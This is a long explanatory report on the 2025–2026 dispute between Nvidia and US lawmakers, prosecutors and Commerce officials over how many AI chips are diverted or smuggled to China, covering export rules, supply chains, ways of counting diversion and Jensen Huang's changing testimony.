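# The dispute between Nvidia and US officials over how many AI chips are diverted to China

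## The export rules and how chips leave the legal supply chain

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2022 US rules have barred it from selling the most powerful of them to China without a licence, and since 2025 the company and US officials have disagreed about how many get there anyway. Nvidia at first said there was no evidence of diversion, while lawmakers, prosecutors and independent analysts described a trade worth billions of dollars. On 3 December 2026 chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smuggling is happening, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The dispute is now about how many chips are diverted, through whom they pass, and what Nvidia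 and the government knew. In an earlier private interview Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the congressional committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The next witness may be Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the rules. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

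### Why China's developers want these chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers very fast, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is far better suited to this than an ordinary central processor because it splits the work among thousands of small cores running at once. Since 2017, Nvidia's GPUs have also contained circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in a single step. Performance also depends on how fast a chip reads its memory and, because large models are spread over many chips, how fast it exchanges data with the others. The export rules have taken both speeds into account.

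Nvidia's lead rests on its hardware and on CUDA, its software framework, which includes libraries tuned for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. They also found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, a developer limited to one generation of chips quickly falls behind. They estimate that the best export-controlled chip had 23.6 times the performance of the best uncontrolled one, until the latest loosening of the rules cut the ratio to 3.54.

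### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it list controlled items and require licences to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. A reseller in Malaysia can therefore break US law by sending a controlled server on to China, even if it does no business in the United States.

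BIS can also act against particular parties. It keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Without first publishing a rule, it can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular product or customer now needs a licence. And it can carry out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said.

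The first broad rule on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, that combined high arithmetic performance with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and set limits on arithmetic performance, both in total and relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS measures the total as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, stayed below the limits.

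On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days after the notice, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. In July, the administration reversed course and opened the way to H20 licences (Fortune, 2025).

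President Trump went further on 8 December 2025. He announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The terms followed on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had until then reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, on several conditions:

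- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment.
- The applicant must list remote users who come from China or seven other places, or whose parent company does.

The concession covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An H200 could now lawfully go to Shanghai on terms unavailable to a Chinese company's data centre in Johor. Licences also did not guarantee sales, and in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook.

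The newest rule closes routes through third countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two parts that bear on diversion. (Readers who look it up will find "super intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence"; an executive order changed the term.)

One part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 TPP, which is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts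 networked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The other part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that dated from the last days of the Biden administration and had never been enforced.

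Because the rules changed over time, a count of diverted chips that doesn't give dates may mix lawful and unlawful sales. An exporter could ship an H20 to China without a licence in March 2025 but needed one for the same chip in May. Shipments to Malaysia generally didn't need a licence until November 2026, so for most of the period in dispute no official had to approve the buyer before the chips left.

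### From Nvidia to the data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which build the chips into servers, or through distributors and resellers.

Suppose Nvidia sells eight chips to a server maker, which builds them into one machine and sells it to a large cloud company. Nvidia knows the server maker, its direct customer, and may well know who the cloud company is. But the server maker holds the records of the order and delivery address, so Nvidia depends on what the server maker passes on.

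On the longer route, the machine goes to a distributor. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. When a reseller delivers the machine to a data centre, three companies stand between Nvidia and the new owner. The data centre's operator may then rent computing time on the machine to a customer, and may be the only one in the chain who deals with that customer.

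Invoices do not reliably show where chips end up, because the country on an invoice, the country of delivery and the nationality of the user can all differ for ordinary reasons. Fortune reported that customers invoiced in Singapore brought Nvidia $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, but Nvidia says the products behind such revenue are "almost always shipped elsewhere". The company also said that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed in Singapore.

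Under the law, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what resellers do only if they have "knowledge" that a reseller intends to divert the goods. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this standard is stricter than it sounds, because warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire and an exporter may not avoid knowledge by refusing to look. Much of the argument over Nvidia's conduct is about which warning signs it had. Nvidia can also set terms for its partners. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (November 2026) that Nvidia was holding cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota.

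The government's information is also incomplete. Exporters file details of shipments that leave the United States, and BIS can read those filings, but they don't show which chips are in a given building today. US rules do not generally require data centres to keep inventory logs for BIS. An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be at a site to confirm that the right ones are there, and often no such list exists.

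Diversion means sending a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted. It can start at any sale in the chain. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides the process into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port, and transshipment through another country. In the cases summarised in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), US prosecutors describe much the same pattern, with buyers that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and altered packaging. Smuggling is diversion that ends with the chips physically in China in breach of US controls. If a Chinese company uses a local front to buy chips for its own data centre in Thailand, that is diversion but not smuggling, because the chips reach a forbidden buyer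 without going to China.

### Five quantities under one name

At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott mentioned smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access in a single sentence (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grouping them is reasonable in a list of concerns but causes confusion when comparing numbers, because people on both sides of the dispute quote figures for at least five different things.

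| Quantity | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alleged diverted | Chips that an indictment or a news report describes as sent to the wrong buyer or country | Whether the allegation is true, and where the chips ended up |
| Chips shown to have reached China | Chips whose arrival rests on admissions, records or physical evidence | How many others arrived unnoticed |
| Chips missing from a site | The gap between recorded deliveries and what inspectors find | Whether the chips are in China, in storage or at another site |
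| Chips used remotely | Chips outside China on which Chinese customers rent time | Whether any chip was smuggled |
| Dollars | The value of the goods at list price or black-market price | How many chips the sum represents |

The number of servers in a smuggling case can be much higher than the number that reached China. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China, according to EconoTimes. Both figures are allegations, and citing 130 as the number smuggled would overstate even the prosecutors' claim by about three quarters. Counting servers at a site can also miss diversion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a count of 2,107 servers included non-working dummies set out after the real machines had left for China.

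Remote access, above all, should be kept out of smuggling totals, because the chips never enter China and using them remotely was not an offence for most of the period. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent time on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully have bought. The November 2026 rule restricts large arrangements of this kind from now on. It is now less clear whether all earlier arrangements were lawful, because the rule includes BIS statements about their status that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

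Estimates of the dollar value of smuggled chips depend on which price is used. Downing put the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips at $2.8 million in November 2026, after a surge. When that price rises, a dollar estimate of smuggling can rise too, even if the number of smuggled chips stays the same. Prosecutors tend to work from invoices, which record what a buyer paid at the start of the chain rather than what the last buyer paid in China.

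Even a clean count of chips has a weakness, because chips differ so much in strength. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Mobile World Live quoted an estimate by the industry blogger Richard Windsor that the H20 has about 14% of the H100's throughput. On that figure, a consignment of 1,000 H20s and 100 H100s contains 1,100 chips but only 240 H100e:

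1,000 × 0.14 + 100 × 1 = 240

The conversion measures arithmetic performance and ignores memory and the links between chips. This omission matters for the H20 because the government cited the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth when it restricted it in April 2025.

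## Nvidia's case that diversion is small, unproven or pointless

Nvidia's main public statements on diversion, from May 2025 to December 2026, give no figure for any of these quantities. They consist of arguments, which people often treat as a single denial. The company has argued that there is no evidence of diversion, that its machines are too bulky for anyone to smuggle many of them, that smuggled chips are of little use without its support, and that it never sold to a buyer it believed was a diverter. Different facts would refute each of these:

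| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| There is no evidence of diversion | One well-documented case |
| The volume is small | A reliable count that comes out large |
| Smuggled chips are of little use | Smuggled chips doing serious work in a Chinese data centre |
| Nvidia did not knowingly sell to diverters | Records showing that its staff believed a buyer was diverting, or would |

Conceding one point therefore settles little about the others. Nvidia could have acted in good faith throughout while smugglers moved a very large number of chips, and a single proven case would give almost no indication of how many chips were diverted.

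### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang made the boldest of these claims on 17 May 2025, in an interview with Bloomberg News in Taipei. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, according to Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. He had joined President Trump's delegation to the Middle East a few days earlier, and he welcomed the administration's decision to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries. His claim also supported Nvidia's position on trade, because there was little reason to keep the rule if no chips were reaching China that way.

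He was confident because, he said, countries and companies know that diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying Nvidia's products, so "they monitor themselves very carefully". This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company that buys every new generation of chips, because it could lose years of supply over one illicit resale. It is much weaker for a small reseller, and weaker still for a front company set up to make a single purchase, which has no future orders to lose.

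"No evidence" could mean that nobody had evidence of diversion, or only that Nvidia had seen none. The broader claim was already doubtful in May 2025 because, as Droulers noted in the same article, Singapore had opened an investigation into Nvidia chip shipments. An investigation isn't proof, but investigators normally have some reason to open one. The narrower claim is easier to defend but tells us less about the scale of diversion. Nvidia knows its direct customers but often can't track the machines beyond them, so it might have seen little evidence even if smugglers had taken a hundred thousand chips.

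Huang later told the Senate that he became aware in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that used Nvidia chips, was diverting them to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). So when he spoke in Taipei, he knew that US officials suspected at least one buyer. He also testified that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* "Around 2025" could mean before or after 17 May, so his testimony doesn't establish that he knew his Taipei statement was wrong, though it does make his use of the word "any" look careless.

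By December 2025 Nvidia was responding to an unverified report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was training its next models on smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to the report, the chips went to "phantom" data centres in unnamed countries, where people dismantled the equipment and took the processors into China. Nvidia called the allegations unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to investigate any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*).

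This was a narrower position than the one Huang took in Taipei, since Nvidia was disputing only one story, and it had a fair point. Someone would have had to equip a data centre, pass inspection, dismantle the machines, get them across a border and rebuild them, risking discovery at every step. Nobody had publicly shown that DeepSeek did this.

"Unsubstantiated" was a fair description of the DeepSeek report, but later events have made "far-fetched" harder to defend. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), the smugglers allegedly put out dummy machines for auditors to see and used heat guns to switch serial numbers.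 Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the case has no stated link to DeepSeek. But the prosecutors' allegations include what had sounded least likely in the DeepSeek story, a site set up to deceive inspectors.

The general claim that there was "no evidence" was already wrong before then. Alleyne also mentions a Justice Department case involving more than $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That case is evidence that the trade exists, whatever it shows about the trade's size.

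### The size and weight argument

In Taipei, Huang also said that nobody would be putting a Grace Blackwell system in a pocket or a backpack, because it weighs "nearly two tons." Grace Blackwell combines Nvidia's own central processors with Blackwell GPUs. The flagship version fills a rack, with as many as 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, and costs millions of dollars.

Huang's argument implies that the volume of smuggling was small, though he did not say so outright. The argument is somewhat persuasive. A person can carry a few loose chips through an airport unnoticed, but a trade in complete racks needs lorries, warehouses, lifting equipment and a destination building with enough power and cooling. Many people would have to take part or ignore it. Each rack is also so expensive that few buyers could afford many.

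The trouble is that smugglers on this scale don't use backpacks. They use freight, as lawful buyers do, and for freight two tons is a modest load. Suppose a rack costs $2 million, about the least that "multimillion-dollar" could mean, and weighs 4,000 pounds, or two US tons:

$2,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = $500 per pound

At that value, transport costs would hardly affect a smuggler's profit. Customs is a greater obstacle, but customs officers rely heavily on documents, which people can forge whatever a shipment weighs. In May 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors sought detention orders for three people they accused of using forged papers to send Nvidia servers to mainland China, according to The Next Web.

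Huang also chose the heaviest product as his example. The $160 million US case involved H100s and H200s, which predate Blackwell and so don't come in Grace Blackwell racks. The Taiwanese prosecutions and the Super Micro case concern servers. In the DeepSeek allegation, the smugglers avoided the weight problem by taking the equipment apart. Even an intact rack, with its frame, cooling and other parts, weighs only about 56 pounds (25 kilograms) for each of its 72 GPUs, roughly as much as a full suitcase.

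Complete racks may be rare in the illicit trade, because a machine with eight GPUs is easier to disguise, store and resell than one with 72. That would affect an estimate in H100-equivalents, since a few racks can hold as much computing power as many older servers. But servers containing the B300, which is also a Blackwell chip, trade on China's grey market, according to The Next Web. So even if racks are too heavy to smuggle easily, Nvidia's newest chips may still reach China in smaller servers.

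### "A dead end" without support

On 24 June 2026, just after Nvidia's annual shareholder meeting, Huang told shareholders that trying to build a data centre from smuggled equipment would be a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair it. He described the most advanced centres as huge, tightly integrated systems that depend on trusted equipment and "continuing support". He was not under oath. Earlier that month he had declined to appear at a public hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

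Huang's argument rests on a sound engineering point. A large training job runs across thousands of chips at once, and if a single chip, cable or network switch fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from a saved copy. In a big enough installation, something is always failing. An operator with a support contract can get a replacement part or a software fix from the supplier, while an operator without one has to keep spares, strip other machines for parts or find someone else to do the repair. These costs rise with the size of the installation, so the argument is strongest for the largest training clusters.

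Huang's argument that smuggled chips are hard to keep running is weaker for small installations. A single server with eight GPUs can run many trained models, and a company with a few dozen servers can buy spare machines to cover some breakdowns. Nvidia refuses to repair smuggled chips, but if independent workshops in China can diagnose faults and replace parts, the chips will last longer than Huang suggested. The buyer will pay more to keep them running.

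Grey-market prices are strong evidence that smuggled equipment has value to the people who buy it. In June 2026 a B300 server cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double its US list price, The Next Web reported. Buyers paid that premium of almost half a million dollars for a machine without a warranty or any help from Nvidia. They would hardly have done so if they expected it to fail before it earned its cost back. The Next Web attributes the rise in price to the enforcement campaign in the United States and Taiwan, so part of it came from scarcity. The price also doesn't show how well the servers worked or how many were sold.

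Nvidia also has to recognise a smuggled chip before it can refuse to support it. In his House interview of 1 December, Huang did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips, according to *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, and the question may have covered Chinese customers who rent chips abroad as well as those who use smuggled ones. Still, if the chief executive cannot say whom Nvidia is helping, its policy of refusing support is a weaker barrier than it sounded in June.

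Huang's warning may have had some value as a deterrent. The Next Web took it as a message to Washington that Nvidia takes the rules seriously, and to potential buyers that they would be wasting their money. It also fits awkwardly with his claim a year earlier that the equipment could not be smuggled, since buyers would then need no warning about smuggled data centres.

### What Nvidia says it knew

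By December 2026 Huang was defending his own conduct as well as the company's. He had resigned in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and had returned to his post later that month. (The two are not related.) The Justice Department was criminally investigating possible export-control violations involving Megaspeed. In *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, Hanson (2026) reports this background and Megaspeed's denial of the allegations.

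In the statement he prepared for two House committees on 1 December, Huang wrote mainly about what he believed: that Nvidia "has complied with all applicable export control and national security laws", and that the company had sold no restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

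This defence is based on the supply chain. Huang told the Senate that computer manufacturers stand between Nvidia and the data centres, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he called the chain "very complicated". On his account, Nvidia can refuse a suspicious customer but cannot control what happens to a machine that another company has built and sold.

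Nvidia can also argue that the government gave it no formal warning about Megaspeed. A company spokesperson told the Financial Times in November that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, although Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter about it. If so, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed before the government formally told it to. The argument has had some effect in Congress. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. Gioino observes that Huang's defence becomes easier if the government suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop.

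Even so, Huang's statement covers only Nvidia's own customers, so it would not be contradicted if a server maker or reseller sold to a known diverter. It also depends on what the seller believed, which is a more lenient test than the legal one. The law includes a duty to follow up warning signs, so a seller that chose not to investigate its suspicions might truthfully say it never believed its customer was a diverter and still be liable.

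Huang learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024, but Nvidia did not block the company until June 2025, so Megaspeed remained eligible to buy for at least five months after he knew. Nvidia acted after inspections in which, Huang told senators, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it "to look at some of the boxes", as Mollman reported. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before the block, according to a government timeline that Gioino cites. None of this proves that anyone at Nvidia believed the chips were going to China, but it does show that there were warning signs, and Nvidia's defence depends on what its staff did about them.

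Huang may not be the best witness on that question. In the House interview, he repeatedly said that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). If Huang left these matters to Teter, his belief is weak evidence of what the compliance staff had found. The committees interviewed Teter the next day. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that the two men's accounts did not match and that he believed Teter's more.

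### What changed under oath

Over three days in December, Huang gave up his claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Accounts of his closed interview on 1 December differ on how much he conceded. In its summary that evening, the Republican majority said he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them, and would not say whether he stood by his statement in Taipei. Meeks went considerably further, saying Huang had "admitted under oath that he now agrees" that some chips had been diverted to China. When the committee released the transcript on 4 December, it described the exchange, on pages 14 to 16, as an admission that there is evidence of smuggling.

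He was plainer in his public testimony on 3 December, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR called this his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that stopping it requires industry and government to cooperate. He also listed new compliance posts, a board committee on national security and a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia uses to help detect smuggling.

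Hanson compared the two written statements before the Senate hearing and found that Huang had softened his position on Megaspeed and removed his assurance about past compliance. In his spoken answers, however, he took back some of that ground:

| Subject | Written, 1 December | Written, 3 December | Spoken, 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with export rules | He believes Nvidia has complied | Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully | Nvidia follows the rules |
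| Megaspeed | It did not divert chips, to the best of his knowledge | He did not believe it was diverting chips | He believes it had not diverted chips |
| Nvidia's customers | Nvidia sold to none that it believed was diverting | The same | He has "great confidence" that they do not send chips to China |

The change in wording on Megaspeed matters because a later finding that the company diverted chips would contradict the statement of 1 December but not the written statement of 3 December, which concerned only what Huang had believed. When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him at the hearing, he again described what Megaspeed had done, saying, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He gave this as the reason his earlier assurances were "not a lie". *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I made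 statements that were truthful." But a belief about one company cannot support his broader claim in Taipei that there was no evidence of *any* diversion.

CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang has "great confidence" in Nvidia's customers. This is now the boldest part of his position. Together with his admission, it implies that the diversion happens further down the chain, among those customers' buyers. Some of it surely does, but prosecutors have charged the co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker that buys directly from Nvidia, with conspiring to send servers to China. A conviction would make Huang's general assurance very hard to maintain, even though it would not show that most customers are unreliable.

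Huang now accepts that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China and that Nvidia cannot stop them by itself. He still denies that Nvidia broke the rules or knowingly sold to a diverter, and that its customers send chips to China. He also says that, as far as he knows, Megaspeed did not send chips there. He has not said how large the problem is. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal". In the House interview, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much revenue the sales had brought in.

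The closest Nvidia has come to quantifying diversion in these exchanges is its statement that US-based customers accounted for 99% of controlled revenue billed in Singapore, but a server can still be diverted after an American company has paid for it. Nvidia's sales records should show how many chips it shipped directly to Megaspeed, but that total would be incomplete. McGuire notes reports that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

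## The case made by lawmakers, prosecutors and Commerce officials

By December, Huang had accepted that smuggling happens. His critics in Washington also say it happens on a large scale, and some say Nvidia knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and few people have made all three. In the table, a dash means that the speaker's quoted remarks do not include that claim.

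| Speaker | Smuggling happens | It is large | Nvidia knew or avoided knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Peters, head of export enforcement at BIS (February 2026) | Yes | – | – |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS (quoted in March 2026) | Yes | Fears that most of it goes unseen | – |
| Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga (March 2026) | Yes | Yes | – |
| Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks (March 2026) | Yes | Yes | Huang's denials may have misled officials |
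| Warren alone (June 2026) | Yes | Yes, "billions of dollars" | Asks what Nvidia's board checked |
| Fifteen security and AI policy specialists (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Ask prosecutors to find out |
| Justice and Commerce departments (November 2026) | Allege it in six investigations | Allege "billions of dollars" | – |
| Representatives John Moolenaar and Brian Mast (December 2026) | Yes | – | Accuse Huang of "willful blindness" |
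| Representative Gregory Meeks (December 2026) | Yes | – | Has questions about Nvidia's compliance |
| Senator Tim Scott (December 2026) | Speaks of it as a possibility | – | Promises to find out |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio (December 2026) | Speaks of it as a possibility | – | – |

### Evidence that smuggling happens

Peters told lawmakers, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to the Lokmat Times. His written testimony cited recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida (Department of Commerce, 2026).

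Kessler, who runs BIS, said that the bureau catches "significant smuggling and illicit exports" but that he worries this is "just the tip of the iceberg". Cotton and Huizenga quoted him in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 20 March 2026 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They did not say when or where he made the remark, and "illicit exports" may cover much more than AI chips.

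On 12 June 2025, less than four weeks after Huang's denial in Taipei, Kessler defended a request for $303 million that would help pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). He also told the House subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips that year, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. If he was right, 20,000 smuggled Nvidia chips would have equalled at least a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

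Cotton and Huizenga cited a long list of evidence of varying strength. Alongside US prosecutions, they cited raids on more than 20 locations in Singapore, after which the authorities there charged three people. They also cited an unnamed US official who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, a claim outsiders cannot check. They noted that Megaspeed had imported more than $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but that figure covers all its Nvidia imports, whether or not any were diverted.

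The two lawmakers wanted BIS to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion, though they did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Their proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification, a technical means of checking roughly where exported chips are after a sale. They argued this would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind".

Some official remarks about Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips are not evidence of smuggling. Axios (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House's top science official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. Moonshot could have bought older chips lawfully or rented newer ones abroad.

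### Evidence that it is large

Warren, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick on 23 March about "large-scale diversion" through Southeast Asian intermediaries. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites the roughly $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment, an allegation about one scheme. It also cites a Financial Times estimate that China obtained at least $1 billion worth of advanced processors in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in 2025. Both figures suggest a substantial trade, but neither covers the whole period or every route.

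The senators also mentioned a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's GPU imports in one year, and reports of Chinese engineers arriving in Malaysia with hard drives. The hard drives are poor evidence of smuggling, because engineers have a reason to carry data to Malaysia if the chips they want to use are there. Using chips that way is closer to remote access than to smuggling.

Politicians have also used two different figures for the Super Micro case. According to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), a Southeast Asian intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went illegally to China. Warren and Banks used the lower figure, while Cotton and Huizenga wrote of "billions". The larger sum is about five times the smaller, so the choice of figure can explain much of the apparent disagreement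 over scale.

Warren herself was less careful on 1 June, when she wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's audit committee. In that letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked whether the committee agreed that diversion "totaling billions of dollars" was a material risk to the company. She gave specific values for two criminal cases, one of which included attempted exports:

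$510 million + $160 million = $670 million

She cited Culper Research to suggest a much larger trade. Culper, a short-seller that would profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. That figure combines illegal diversion with sales supported by Southeast Asian intermediaries. Some of those sales may have been lawful, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling alone.

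### No official total

No US agency has published an estimate of the total number or value of chips diverted or smuggled. Agencies have published the values of individual cases and one rough total based on allegations.

In a joint statement on Megaspeed on 17 November 2026, the Justice and Commerce departments said that authorities under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors" (Department of Justice, 2026). The departments did not say how many chips this represented or how many reached China, and they made no allowance for undetected smuggling. The "billions" figure also seems to depend on counting the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion. 黃 (2026) pointed out in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the departments gave neither a number of chips nor a value for Megaspeed itself.

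The departments also mentioned an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties across export control cases. In his written testimony of 14 July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) put BIS penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. The rise is no guide to chip smuggling, because none of the three large settlements he described involved AI chips. They concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and a mixture of micro-electronics and automotive software.

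Kessler gave a better clue when he testified that BIS investigators had "more cases and leads than they can handle". Overworked investigators miss things, so this is a reason to expect some undetected smuggling. But Kessler was also asking Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669 posts, so he had a strong incentive to emphasise the backlog. It would be more useful to know how many of those leads concerned AI chips and how many chips were involved.

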